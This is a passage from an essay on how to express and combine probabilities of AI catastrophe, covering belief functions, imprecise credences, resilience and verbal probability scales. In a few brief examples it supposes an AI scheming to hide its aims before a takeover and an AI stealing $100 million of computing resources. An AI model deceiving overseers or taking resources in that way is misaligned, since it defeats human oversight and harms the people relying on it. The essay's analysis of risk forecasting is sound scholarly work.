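The example also depends on how Lohn turns a triplet into a probability. His formula, p = C/(C + N), leaves out ignorance. The common alternative, p = C + I/2, splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes and can give a very different result.

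| Triplet [C, N, I] | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Concerned, another version: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Some evidence for, none against: [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.63 |

With an equal split, the two groups differ by a factor of two instead of 250. Lohn seems to have had both formulas in mind, because the footnote that gives the first formula also describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, which would lead to the second.

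His formula is right if the unseen part of the evidence resembles the seen part. That is a reasonable guess for the die, where it means that a third of the unseen faces have stars. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the formula extrapolates from 0.4% of the evidence to the rest. If C rose from 0.001 to 0.002, the probability would rise from 25% to 40%. An expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would have to give it a probability of 100%.

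An equal split avoids these jumps, but it is the principle of indifference again, so the result depends on how many outcomes we list.

The triplet for AI also needs a figure for ignorance, and it is unclear how to get one. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have. With the die, the answer is half, because you have seen three of its six equally likely faces. Nobody knows how many possible outcomes AI has, or whether they are equally likely.

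Lohn suggests that high Plausibility might motivate stronger policies, but a government can't base a policy on Plausibility alone, because almost any outcome has high Plausibility when there is little evidence. In [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], for example, the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.997 and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.999. Lohn's practical advice is more modest. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, which is useful even if no one calculates a triplet.

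### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If neither assigns any weight to ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn works through two rules for combining these triplets, and both treat the experts as independent sources of evidence.

Both rules start by multiplying the experts' weights, which gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining weight, 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

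The results change again if we treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or if both experts have read the same evidence. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of the experts' weights and rescales the products.

| Assumption | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
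| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| No ignorance, same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If one expert gives a catastrophe a 15% probability and another gives it 20%, Dempster's rule combines these to 4.2%. That is correct if both experts started at 50% and then independently found evidence against a catastrophe, because the two findings together are stronger than either alone. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule, partly because it can make a coin look much more biased than either source of evidence suggests.

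If both experts started at 10%, each found evidence *for* a catastrophe. The first expert's odds rose from 1:9 to 3:17, a factor of about 1.6, and the second's rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Applying both factors to the starting odds gives odds of about 0.4, or a probability of 28%. The choice between 4% and 28% depends on the experts' starting probability, which neither triplet records.

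Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, defends the rule by setting out assumptions that make it the only possible one. That doesn't help us decide whether two AI experts meet those assumptions. People who work on AI risk read each other's papers, so their judgements are rarely independent.

Lohn concedes that the rules sometimes give paradoxical results, and cites a 1986 article by Lotfi Zadeh. Dempster's rule can easily produce such a result. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will bring prosperity and 1% certain that it will cause extinction, while another is 99% certain of a dictatorship and 1% certain of extinction. They agree only on extinction, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict and rescales 0.0001 to 1, so extinction becomes certain even though both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves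 Belief in extinction at 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance, which is more sensible, but we then learn almost nothing from the experts.

### Pearl's objections to Belief

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objects to the combination rules and also questions basing decisions on Belief. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), he interprets Belief as the probability that the available evidence *proves* a claim. An engineer looking for the fault in a circuit wants the probability that a component is broken, not the probability that it must be broken because nothing else could explain the symptoms.

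His best example works with the die. Pick one of the unseen faces. A friend tosses a fair coin and guesses "star" if it lands heads and "blank" if it lands tails. You get $1,000 if the guess is right. Whatever is on the face, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning. But your Belief that you will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it while the face is hidden. If you learn that the face has a star, your Belief jumps to 1/2, because heads now guarantees a win. If you learn that it is blank, your Belief also jumps to 1/2. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to see the face, although she knows in advance that her chance of winning will be 50% whatever she sees. (In Pearl's version, the guess is about whether a sandwich contains ham or turkey.)

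Belief and Plausibility also can't express some simple kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose three companies are competing to build the first superintelligence, and a forecaster knows only that none has more than a 50% chance of winning. Her bounds for each company are 0 and 1/2. An upper bound of 1/2 for one company means a Belief of 1/2 that one of the other two will win. Since no single company has any Belief, each of the three pairs must have its own weight of 1/2. These weights would add up to 1.5, but their total can't exceed 1. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes belief functions as a special case of lower probabilities, the general name for lower bounds like these.

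Pearl's third example is the old three prisoners puzzle, in the version Shafer uses. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard who knows the outcome to name another prisoner who will be released, and the guard names Carl. Art's chance of dying is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard would choose between Bob and Carl if Art were the one to be executed, which we don't know. Dempster's method gives exactly 1/2 instead of a range, and would have given the same answer if the guard had named Bob.

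Shafer replies in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* that ordinary probability has this problem too. If Art updates only on "Carl will be released", he also gets 1/2. The mistake is to ignore the protocol, the rule that determines what the guard can say. If the guard would choose evenly between Bob and Carl, Art's chance of dying stays at 1/3. Similarly, what we learn from a good safety test result published by an AI company depends on whether the company would have published a bad one.

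Shafer is right about the puzzle, but after his reply, users of the theory still need to know when its rules are safe to apply. In his later *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl asked him for a test that would exclude the prisoners puzzle without excluding most practical uses. Pearl also questioned whether belief functions are worth the trouble if people must convert them to ordinary probabilities before making a decision.

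Pearl does see some value in them. When people say they are "20% sure" of something, they often mean that they have a little evidence for it, not that it is probably false. Lohn suspects that some people mean their p(doom) figures this way. If someone says "25%" and means [0.25, 0, 0.75], she has some reason to expect a catastrophe and no reason to rule one out, so a listener would be wrong to infer that she sees a 75% chance of safety.

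### Using a set of probabilities

Pearl's coin example causes no difficulty for someone who describes her beliefs with a set of probabilities. Her set can include every probability from 0 to 1 that the hidden face has a star. Each member of the set gives the friend's guess a 50% chance of being right, so her credence in winning is exactly 1/2 both before and after she sees the face.

This is an imprecise credence. For the roll of the die, the hidden faces could have zero, one, two or three stars, so the chance of a star could be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. If she isn't willing to say how likely each case is, her credence is the whole range from 1/6 to 4/6. The range matches the Belief and Plausibility from before, but the set contains more information, such as the fact that whenever the chance of a star is 2/6, the chance of a blank is 4/6.

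The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce argue that an imprecise credence can be the correct response to the evidence, even for someone with unlimited time and brainpower. In Levi's view, an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga (2010) quotes both of them in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* before arguing against them. He illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that toothpaste comes next should be 54% and not 18% or 91%.

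Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about a second coin. The evidence is balanced in both cases, so a single credence in heads would be 1/2 for each. Imprecise credences would be 1/2 for the first coin and the range from 0 to 1 for the second.

One participant in online debates about AI forecasts applies this to superintelligence. He argues that a forecaster's intuitions are only as reliable as whatever produced them, and that forecasters have had almost no feedback on questions of this kind. He concludes that ranges should widen gradually as questions become less like anything people have forecast before. He still accepts probabilities and thinks some claims about AI are more likely than others. A critic replied that a range isn't a probability if the forecaster won't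 say where its middle is.

### Acting on a range

The simplest decision rule is unanimity, which ranks one act above another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. For a precaution, this works like the lower and upper bounds from Ngo's list. The rule settles whether to take the precaution if the threshold lies outside the range, but not if it lies inside, because taking the precaution then has the higher expected value under only some of the probabilities in the set.

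Having no answer is different from being indifferent. A one-dollar discount on either of two options should settle the choice if you are indifferent between them, but it usually won't if you are undecided because the probabilities in your set favor different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* counts it as an advantage of ranges that they can represent this difference, since people face choices of both kinds. But a government that is undecided still has to choose an option, even if that option is to do nothing.

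Elga argues that no rational person could hold an imprecise credence, because no acceptable rule says how to act on one. His argument uses two bets, offered one straight after the other, and it works with our die:

- Bet A loses $10 if the roll shows a star and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the roll shows a star and loses $10 if it doesn't.

You know about both bets in advance, and you learn nothing between them. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if p is the chance of a star, the expected value is 15 − 25p dollars for Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars for Bet B.

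| Chance of a star | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | +$10.83 | −$5.83 | +$5 |
| 4/6 | −$1.67 | +$6.67 | +$5 |

For each bet, some probabilities in the range favour taking it and others favour refusing. The unanimity rule therefore allows you to refuse Bet A and then Bet B, which leaves you with nothing when you could have had $5. A person with one precise credence would always take at least one of the bets, because she takes Bet A if her credence is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4.

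You could avoid the problem by acting on the midpoint of the range, which for the die is 5/12, the same number you get by splitting the ignorance equally. Elga objects that a midpoint rule makes the range pointless. If your evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 5/12, it is also too thin to justify a maximum price of exactly $41.67 for a ticket that pays $100 if a star comes up.

Some defenders of imprecise credences have replied by finding rules that forbid refusing both bets but don't use a midpoint, and the Encyclopedia reports that Elga has accepted this in a correction to his paper. Others, such as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, think it can be reasonable to refuse both, and point out that the stricter rules lead to strange choices in other cases.

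The unanimity rule is more convincing when applied to a whole plan. "Take both" beats "refuse both" by $5 at every probability in the range, so a person who chooses her plan before the first bet will never choose to refuse both. She still has to stick to the plan when she is offered each bet. This gives governments a reason to assess related AI policies together, because two policies that each seem optional may be clearly worth adopting as a pair.

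### Ranges that widen with evidence

Roger White objects that an imprecise credence can become less precise when you learn something that seems irrelevant. We can adapt his example to the die. Someone looks at one of the unseen faces. On a fair coin, she writes the truth about the face ("star" or "blank") on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. She covers the markings that show which side is which, then tosses the coin. Before you look at the coin, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2.

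The coin lands with "star" facing up, so it has landed heads if the face really has a star and tails if it doesn't. Since your credence that the face has a star runs from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now runs from 0 to 1 as well, a widening that philosophers call dilation. The same would have happened if "blank" had come up, so you knew beforehand that looking would replace a precise credence with complete uncertainty. It seems, then, that you should either have been completely uncertain from the start or not have looked.

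The usual reply is that the word on the coin is relevant. The set of probabilities is like a committee. A member who is 90% sure that the face has a star should become 90% sure of heads when "star" comes up, and a member who is 10% sure should drop to 10%. Each reasons correctly, and each would have moved the opposite way if "blank" had come up. Only a member at exactly 1/2 learns nothing. The range is the same after either word, but the members with the high and low values swap places.

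This explains dilation but doesn't make it harmless. I. J. Good proved that free information can never lower the expected value of decisions made by someone with precise credences. Dilation undermines that result for people with imprecise credences, although Bradley and Steele think they can save part of it. Dilation and conflicting evidence also both mean that the width of a range doesn't measure how much evidence someone has. If one reliable witness tells you that a coin is biased towards heads and another tells you that it is biased towards tails, you know more than before, but your range may still be wide.

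A range can also fail to respond to evidence. If the ends are 10% and 90%, as for our sceptic and pessimist, strong evidence moves both. If the ends are 0 and 100%, no amount of ordinary evidence moves either, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds and cannot change odds of zero or infinity. Someone who expresses complete ignorance about AI risk this way can therefore never narrow that range. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting with no opinion. People who give a range need ends above 0 and below 100%, and should be able to explain their choice.

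### Scoring a range

With the Brier rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. Several proofs show that no ordinary scoring rule can do the same for ranges. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves this for forecasters who follow the unanimity rule. A scoring rule can make honesty at least as good as every alternative under every probability in the forecaster's set only by giving all reports the same score, which leaves her no incentive to be honest.

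A forecaster with a range often can't say which report would score best, because the answer depends on which probability in the range she uses. Her credence in a star, for example, might be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Singh and colleagues solve this by bringing in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a buyer says he will convert any range to its midpoint and pay according to the Brier score of that number. The forecaster can now compare reports, but she does just as well by reporting 5/12 as by reporting the whole range.

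The buyer can prevent this by choosing the mixture at random after she reports. He draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and uses

(1 − λ) × lower end + λ × upper end.

If she settles her own indecision with the same λ, her best report makes his mixture equal to hers for every λ he might draw, so she must report both ends truthfully. If he draws λ evenly from 0 to 1, reporting only 5/12 adds 1/48, or about 0.02, to her expected Brier penalty. Singh and colleagues prove that under randomised rules of this kind, an honest range is the unique best report.

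This is an advance, but it works only if the forecaster accepts the buyer's λ as a way of settling her own doubts and someone observes the outcome. A lottery over λ is therefore no better than the Brier rule at scoring a forecast of extinction.

People could also check many ranges at once. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, and gives a weaker version of the test for ranges. Suppose we roll 60 dice like Lohn's, each with its own three hidden faces. The lower ends of the ranges add up to 10 and the upper ends to 40, so the ranges pass if between 10 and 40 stars come up. A forecaster who says "0 to 1" every time always passes, so the test also needs to reward narrow ranges, and someone must decide how large that reward should be.

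### Keeping one number and saying how far it would move

People who want to keep a single credence can instead use resilience to express the difference between Joyce's two coins. Resilience is how little a credence is expected to move when new evidence arrives. The credence of 1/2 for the familiar coin will hardly change after one more toss, but the credence for the unknown coin will change a lot.

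A beta distribution makes this exact. Beta(a, b) describes someone's credence about an unknown success rate, and her credence that the next trial will succeed is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees 99 successes and 99 failures, she ends up with Beta(100, 100).

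| New evidence | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 101/201 ≈ 0.502 |
| Ten successes in a row | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | 110/210 ≈ 0.52 |

Low resilience doesn't mean that someone expects her credence to rise or fall. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, one success would move her credence from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure would move it to 1/3. She thinks these are equally likely, so the average of the two is still 1/2.

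Resilience makes no difference to a single decision that someone has to make now. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, cites a proof that when such a system processes a single case, it should ignore the uncertainty about each probability and use the average. The Encyclopedia treats this as a weakness, because many people would rather bet on the familiar coin and resilience can't justify that preference. Someone who thinks the preference is a mistake won't see this as a weakness.

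Resilience does matter if a decision can wait. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only above a probability of 0.6, and both people can watch one trial before deciding. For the person with Beta(100, 100), no single result could change the decision, so watching is worth nothing. For the person with Beta(1, 1), a success would raise the credence to 0.67 and give the precaution a net benefit of 6.7% of the loss. A success has a 50% chance, so watching is worth about 3% of the loss, which could be a large sum.

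Resilience also matters when the same unknown affects several cases. The probability that the next two trials both succeed is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 with Beta(1, 1), but only about 1/4 with Beta(100, 100). Similarly, if two AI systems rely on the same untested safety method, and the method has a 50% chance of failing in each, the chance that it fails in both is higher than the 25% it would be if the failures were independent.

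The die shows how someone could report resilience in words. If each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12. Seeing one more face would raise this to 6/12 or lower it to 4/12. Someone who has seen all the faces of a twelve-sided die, five of which have stars, also has a credence of 5/12, but looking at the die again wouldn't change it.

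A forecaster could say, for example, "My credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%. If an AI system steals $100 million of computing resources by 2030, I will raise it to 25%, and if not, I will lower it to 8%." Listeners can infer that she gives the theft a probability of 2/17, or about 12%, because only that figure makes the two later credences average 10%. If she says the theft is more likely than not, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

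A credence can be resilient without good evidence behind it. The pessimist who expects a scheming AI to hide its aims will stay close to 90% whatever happens before the takeover. His credence is as hard to move as that of someone who has tossed a coin 200 times, but he has no comparable evidence for it. So it helps to ask both what evidence would change a person's credence and what evidence produced it.

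Low resilience also differs from the day-to-day unsteadiness that Christiano admitted to in his own numbers, which could move without any new evidence. That unsteadiness is closer to measurement error.

### Matching the format to the defect

None of these formats helps if an outcome has no agreed definition. Forecasters do better to choose one definition or, as Christiano did, give a separate probability for each.

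If people disagree about the weights, a range is the most honest choice, provided that its author says which assumptions produce each end. Resilience can't replace the range, because Beta(1, 1) already gives equal weight to every success rate, and equal weights are one of the things in dispute.

Belief and Plausibility suit a narrower problem, in which the evidence settles a known share of the possibilities and leaves the rest open, as with the die. A company that has tested an AI agent on half of its usual tasks is in roughly this position if it knows how often each task comes up, but someone forecasting extinction is not.

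A single number with a statement of resilience works best when people accept the weights but have little evidence and expect to get more. It is also the most useful format for an outcome that nobody can check directly, because the forecaster commits to how the number would change in response to events that people can observe.

People can also combine formats. Suppose someone gives a range of 5–40% for the extinction of humanity by 2037, and adds that a warning sign is ten times as likely to appear if extinction is coming as if it isn't. If the sign appears, the range should move to 34–87%. Both ends are higher, but the range has widened from 35 points to 53, so anyone who looked only at its width would think the person had become less informed.

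## Experiments on words, numbers and precision

Most people who talk about risk in public use words, not ranges or triplets. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put its chances at about 30%, but wrote to him that it had "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the officer who wrote the report expected people to take "fair" to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

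### "A serious possibility"

Sherman Kent had run into the same problem ten years earlier. He sat on the Board of National Estimates, which prepared intelligence forecasts for the US government. In March 1951 the board warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was shaken because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

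Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant by the phrase they had agreed on. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The board had already issued 28 other estimates in much the same way. In a follow-up estimate, analysts wrote that new military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the conclusion that an attack was a serious possibility.

No attack came. Under the Brier rule, the member who had put the chance at 20% would have scored 0.04, Kent would have scored 0.42, and the member who had put it at 80% would have scored 0.64. The board's published forecast can't be scored, because "serious possibility" isn't a number.

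Kent and a colleague tried to fix this with a table of phrases. They began with eleven but cut them to five, because they decided that the evidence rarely supported such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them.

| Phrase | Centre | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
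| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

On this scale, someone who gives a 10% chance that AI kills all humans should say that it almost certainly won't. Few listeners would guess that the speaker was alarmed. Kent warned his readers about this kind of misunderstanding. If he wrote that Castro would almost certainly not shoot down an American spy plane, there was still an appreciable chance, perhaps 5%, that Castro would try. The table also has no phrase for a 15% chance, or for anything between zero and 2%, where many people put the risk of extinction.

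Kent kept the word "possible", without adjectives, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Critics who think p(doom) has no basis might want to use it the same way. But the word applies to a great many things, and Kent's own example was a ten-horse race that any of the horses could win, including one with three legs.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would ignore the definitions and take away only a general impression. Kent deplored this but admitted that it was true, and later experiments suggest the same.

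### How readers understand "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses seven standard phrases for probability and defines them in its reports. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes an experiment he and his colleagues ran to test whether readers understand these phrases. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports, such as a statement that heat waves would very likely become more frequent. For each sentence, they estimated the intended probability and gave a lower and an upper bound.

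The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had the definitions in a separate table, as readers of the reports do. The other group also saw the numbers beside each phrase, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". The last two columns show how many estimates fell within the panel's definition.

| Phrase | Panel's definition | Separate table | Numbers beside the phrase |
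|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. If people interpret statements about AI the same way, many will assume a much higher figure when an expert calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 2%.

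Printing the numbers beside the phrases roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme phrases. It also made people's estimates less scattered and brought the estimates of speakers of different languages closer together. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a study in which German accountants assigned significantly lower probabilities to the phrases in international accounting standards than American accountants did.

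Even so, most participants gave an estimate outside the printed range. One of the researchers thought people let their opinions colour their answers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. An earlier American experiment also linked people's interpretations to their ideology and views on climate change. A participant who doubted that heat waves would become more frequent may have given her own estimate instead of the one the phrase was meant to convey. If so, she understood the phrase but disagreed with it, and no format would have changed her answer.

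Budescu recommends always printing the numbers, and letting authors give a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", when the evidence supports it. He would also change the definitions to match everyday speech. He and his colleagues worked out new cutoffs from what American participants said the phrases meant, then checked them against how British and Australian participants had read the panel's sentences. About 40% of the estimates fit the new definitions, while 26% fit the panel's.

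Part of that gain comes from widening the bands for the extreme phrases, since more answers fall into a wider band however people understood the phrase. Wider bands are also less precise, so if "very likely" covers everything from 85% up, the panel needs another phrase to tell readers that something is 95% likely.

A phrase can also draw attention to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can both describe a 5% chance, but "it is unlikely that AI will kill everyone" sounds reassuring, while "there is a small probability that AI will kill everyone" sounds like a warning. The IPCC recommends negative phrases like "unlikely" for low probabilities. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues argue against this in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025).

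### Likelihood and confidence

Readers can't tell from a phrase such as "very likely" how good the evidence is. The IPCC therefore also states its confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

US intelligence agencies have a similar system, set out in a directive called ICD 203. It divides probabilities into seven bands, including "remote" for 1–5%, "even chance" for 45–55% and "almost certain" for 95–99%. Analysts can separately state low, moderate or high confidence, based on how sound their basis for the estimate is. Confidence in this sense is close to resilience, and Joyce's familiar coin differs from his unknown one in this respect.

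Analysts often seem to confuse probability with confidence. Friedman and colleagues point to the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It includes a scale of fourteen probability terms, but its key judgments use none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence".

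Readers can't separate likelihood from confidence if the writers haven't. The National Security Agency may have thought the claim was 90% likely but had thinner evidence than the other agencies, or it may have thought the claim was only 70% likely. A president who would impose sanctions only above 80% needs to know which. Friedman and colleagues treat the three confidence levels as a crude probability scale because they think "high confidence" presumably conveys a higher likelihood than "moderate confidence".

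Statements about AI can easily cause the same confusion. "I have low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe" could mean that the speaker thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or that she thinks it is quite likely but has little evidence. She could avoid this by giving a probability and then describing her evidence in a separate sentence.

### Numbers that fit the decision

Studies of weather forecasts suggest that ordinary people can use numerical probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments in which Joslyn and colleagues varied whether a forecast's wording was positive or negative, whether it used percentages or frequencies, and whether the probability was high or low. These features made much less difference than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. For instance, people made few errors when they were given the probability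 that the wind would be above 20 knots. Wind above 20 knots is a threshold event, so this result is a practical reason to choose thresholds with a decision in mind.

Researchers have disagreed about whether "10%" or "1 time in 10" is easier to understand. Earlier work favoured frequencies, but Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a weather forecast better when it was expressed as a probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a larger chance than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number.

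Writers can get around these problems by giving both formats, as in "a 5% success rate, so it will work for five out of every 100 people". This is harder with extinction, because there is only one humanity and no agreed set of cases to compare it with.

### How much rounding costs

Intelligence agencies have often defended using words for probabilities by arguing that numbers would suggest more rigour than their judgements have. In a widely used textbook, Mark Lowenthal asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If there is no other difference, rounding forecasts should do no harm. It might even improve them, because overconfident people choose probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, and rounding can move these towards the middle.

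Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. Using two bands represents phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Using three represents low, moderate and high confidence, so any forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. The researchers also tried seven equal bands and the seven unequal ones in the official guidelines. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

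| Forecasters | Official seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6% | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 2% | 12% | 31% |

A few questions push up the superforecasters' average losses. Rounding to two bands made their score 562% worse on average but 142% worse on the median question, which is still a large loss.

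The Brier formula explains why good forecasters lose the most from rounding. Rounding a true probability of p to f adds (f − p)² to the unavoidable penalty of p(1 − p). For an event with a 2% chance, the unavoidable penalty is about 0.02. Rounding 2% to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bands, adds 0.053 and makes the total penalty almost four times as large. For an event with a 40% chance, the same rounding adds 0.0225 to an unavoidable 0.24, an increase of only 9%.

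The superforecasters' results follow this pattern. Rounding their forecasts to seven equal bands made their scores 86% worse in the lowest and highest bands, but only 2% worse near 50%. For forecasts between 57% and 71%, where Lowenthal's example falls, rounding made scores 7% worse for superforecasters and 2% worse for everyone together. So Lowenthal was wrong that the difference is only one of conviction, though he was nearly right for most forecasters.

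The loss from the official bands was consistent and statistically significant, but it averaged only 0.7%. Whether that matters depends on the decision. The official bands do well because they are narrow at the ends of the scale, where precision is most valuable. For example, a forecast of 2% falls in the "remote" band and becomes 3%.

However, the calculation assumes that readers translate each phrase into the middle of its official band, and most readers in Budescu's experiment didn't. If an event has a 95% chance and a reader takes "very likely" to mean 70%, the misreading adds 0.0625 to an unavoidable penalty of 0.0475, more than doubling the total. Adding a number to the phrase may therefore help more by preventing misunderstandings than by preserving the forecaster's precision.

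### Whose precision is useful

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels of probability each person could usefully distinguish, which they defined as the smallest number of bands to which that person's forecasts could be rounded without becoming measurably worse. The average superforecaster could distinguish about eleven. Eleven equal bands are each about nine percentage points wide, so this result doesn't show that anyone can tell 37% from 38%. The estimate depends partly on how many forecasts a person made, since small losses of accuracy are easier to detect in a larger sample.

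People with an hour of training in probability could distinguish more levels than those without it, and people in teams could distinguish more than those working alone. The project assigned training and teams at random, so they probably caused these differences. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. This counts against the idea that only mathematically minded people should use numbers.

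Very low and very high forecasts were an exception. For the forecasters as a group, rounding everything below 14% to about 7% made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the score on the median question. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median score improved by 7.5%. So when an ordinary forecaster said 1% or 2%, the extra precision often did not improve accuracy. Many statements about human extinction from AI give probabilities in this range.

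These results may not apply to p(doom). The tournament's organisers wrote every question precisely enough for judges to record the outcome, and participants forecast an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions from their data about forecasts several years ahead. Forecasts of extinction usually look much further ahead, and nobody can score them.

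A good record on short questions about politics may not carry over to AI either. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose extinction estimates came up earlier, also forecast some near-term advances in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such results, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

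All four results depended on the same general progress in AI, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the superforecasters did about as well as the experts across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Still, 2.3% looks like a careful number, and readers could not tell from its decimal place how little experience it was based on.

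### From 2% to one in 30 million

Rounding a forecast changes it by a few points, but the institute found that changing the form of a question can change the answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

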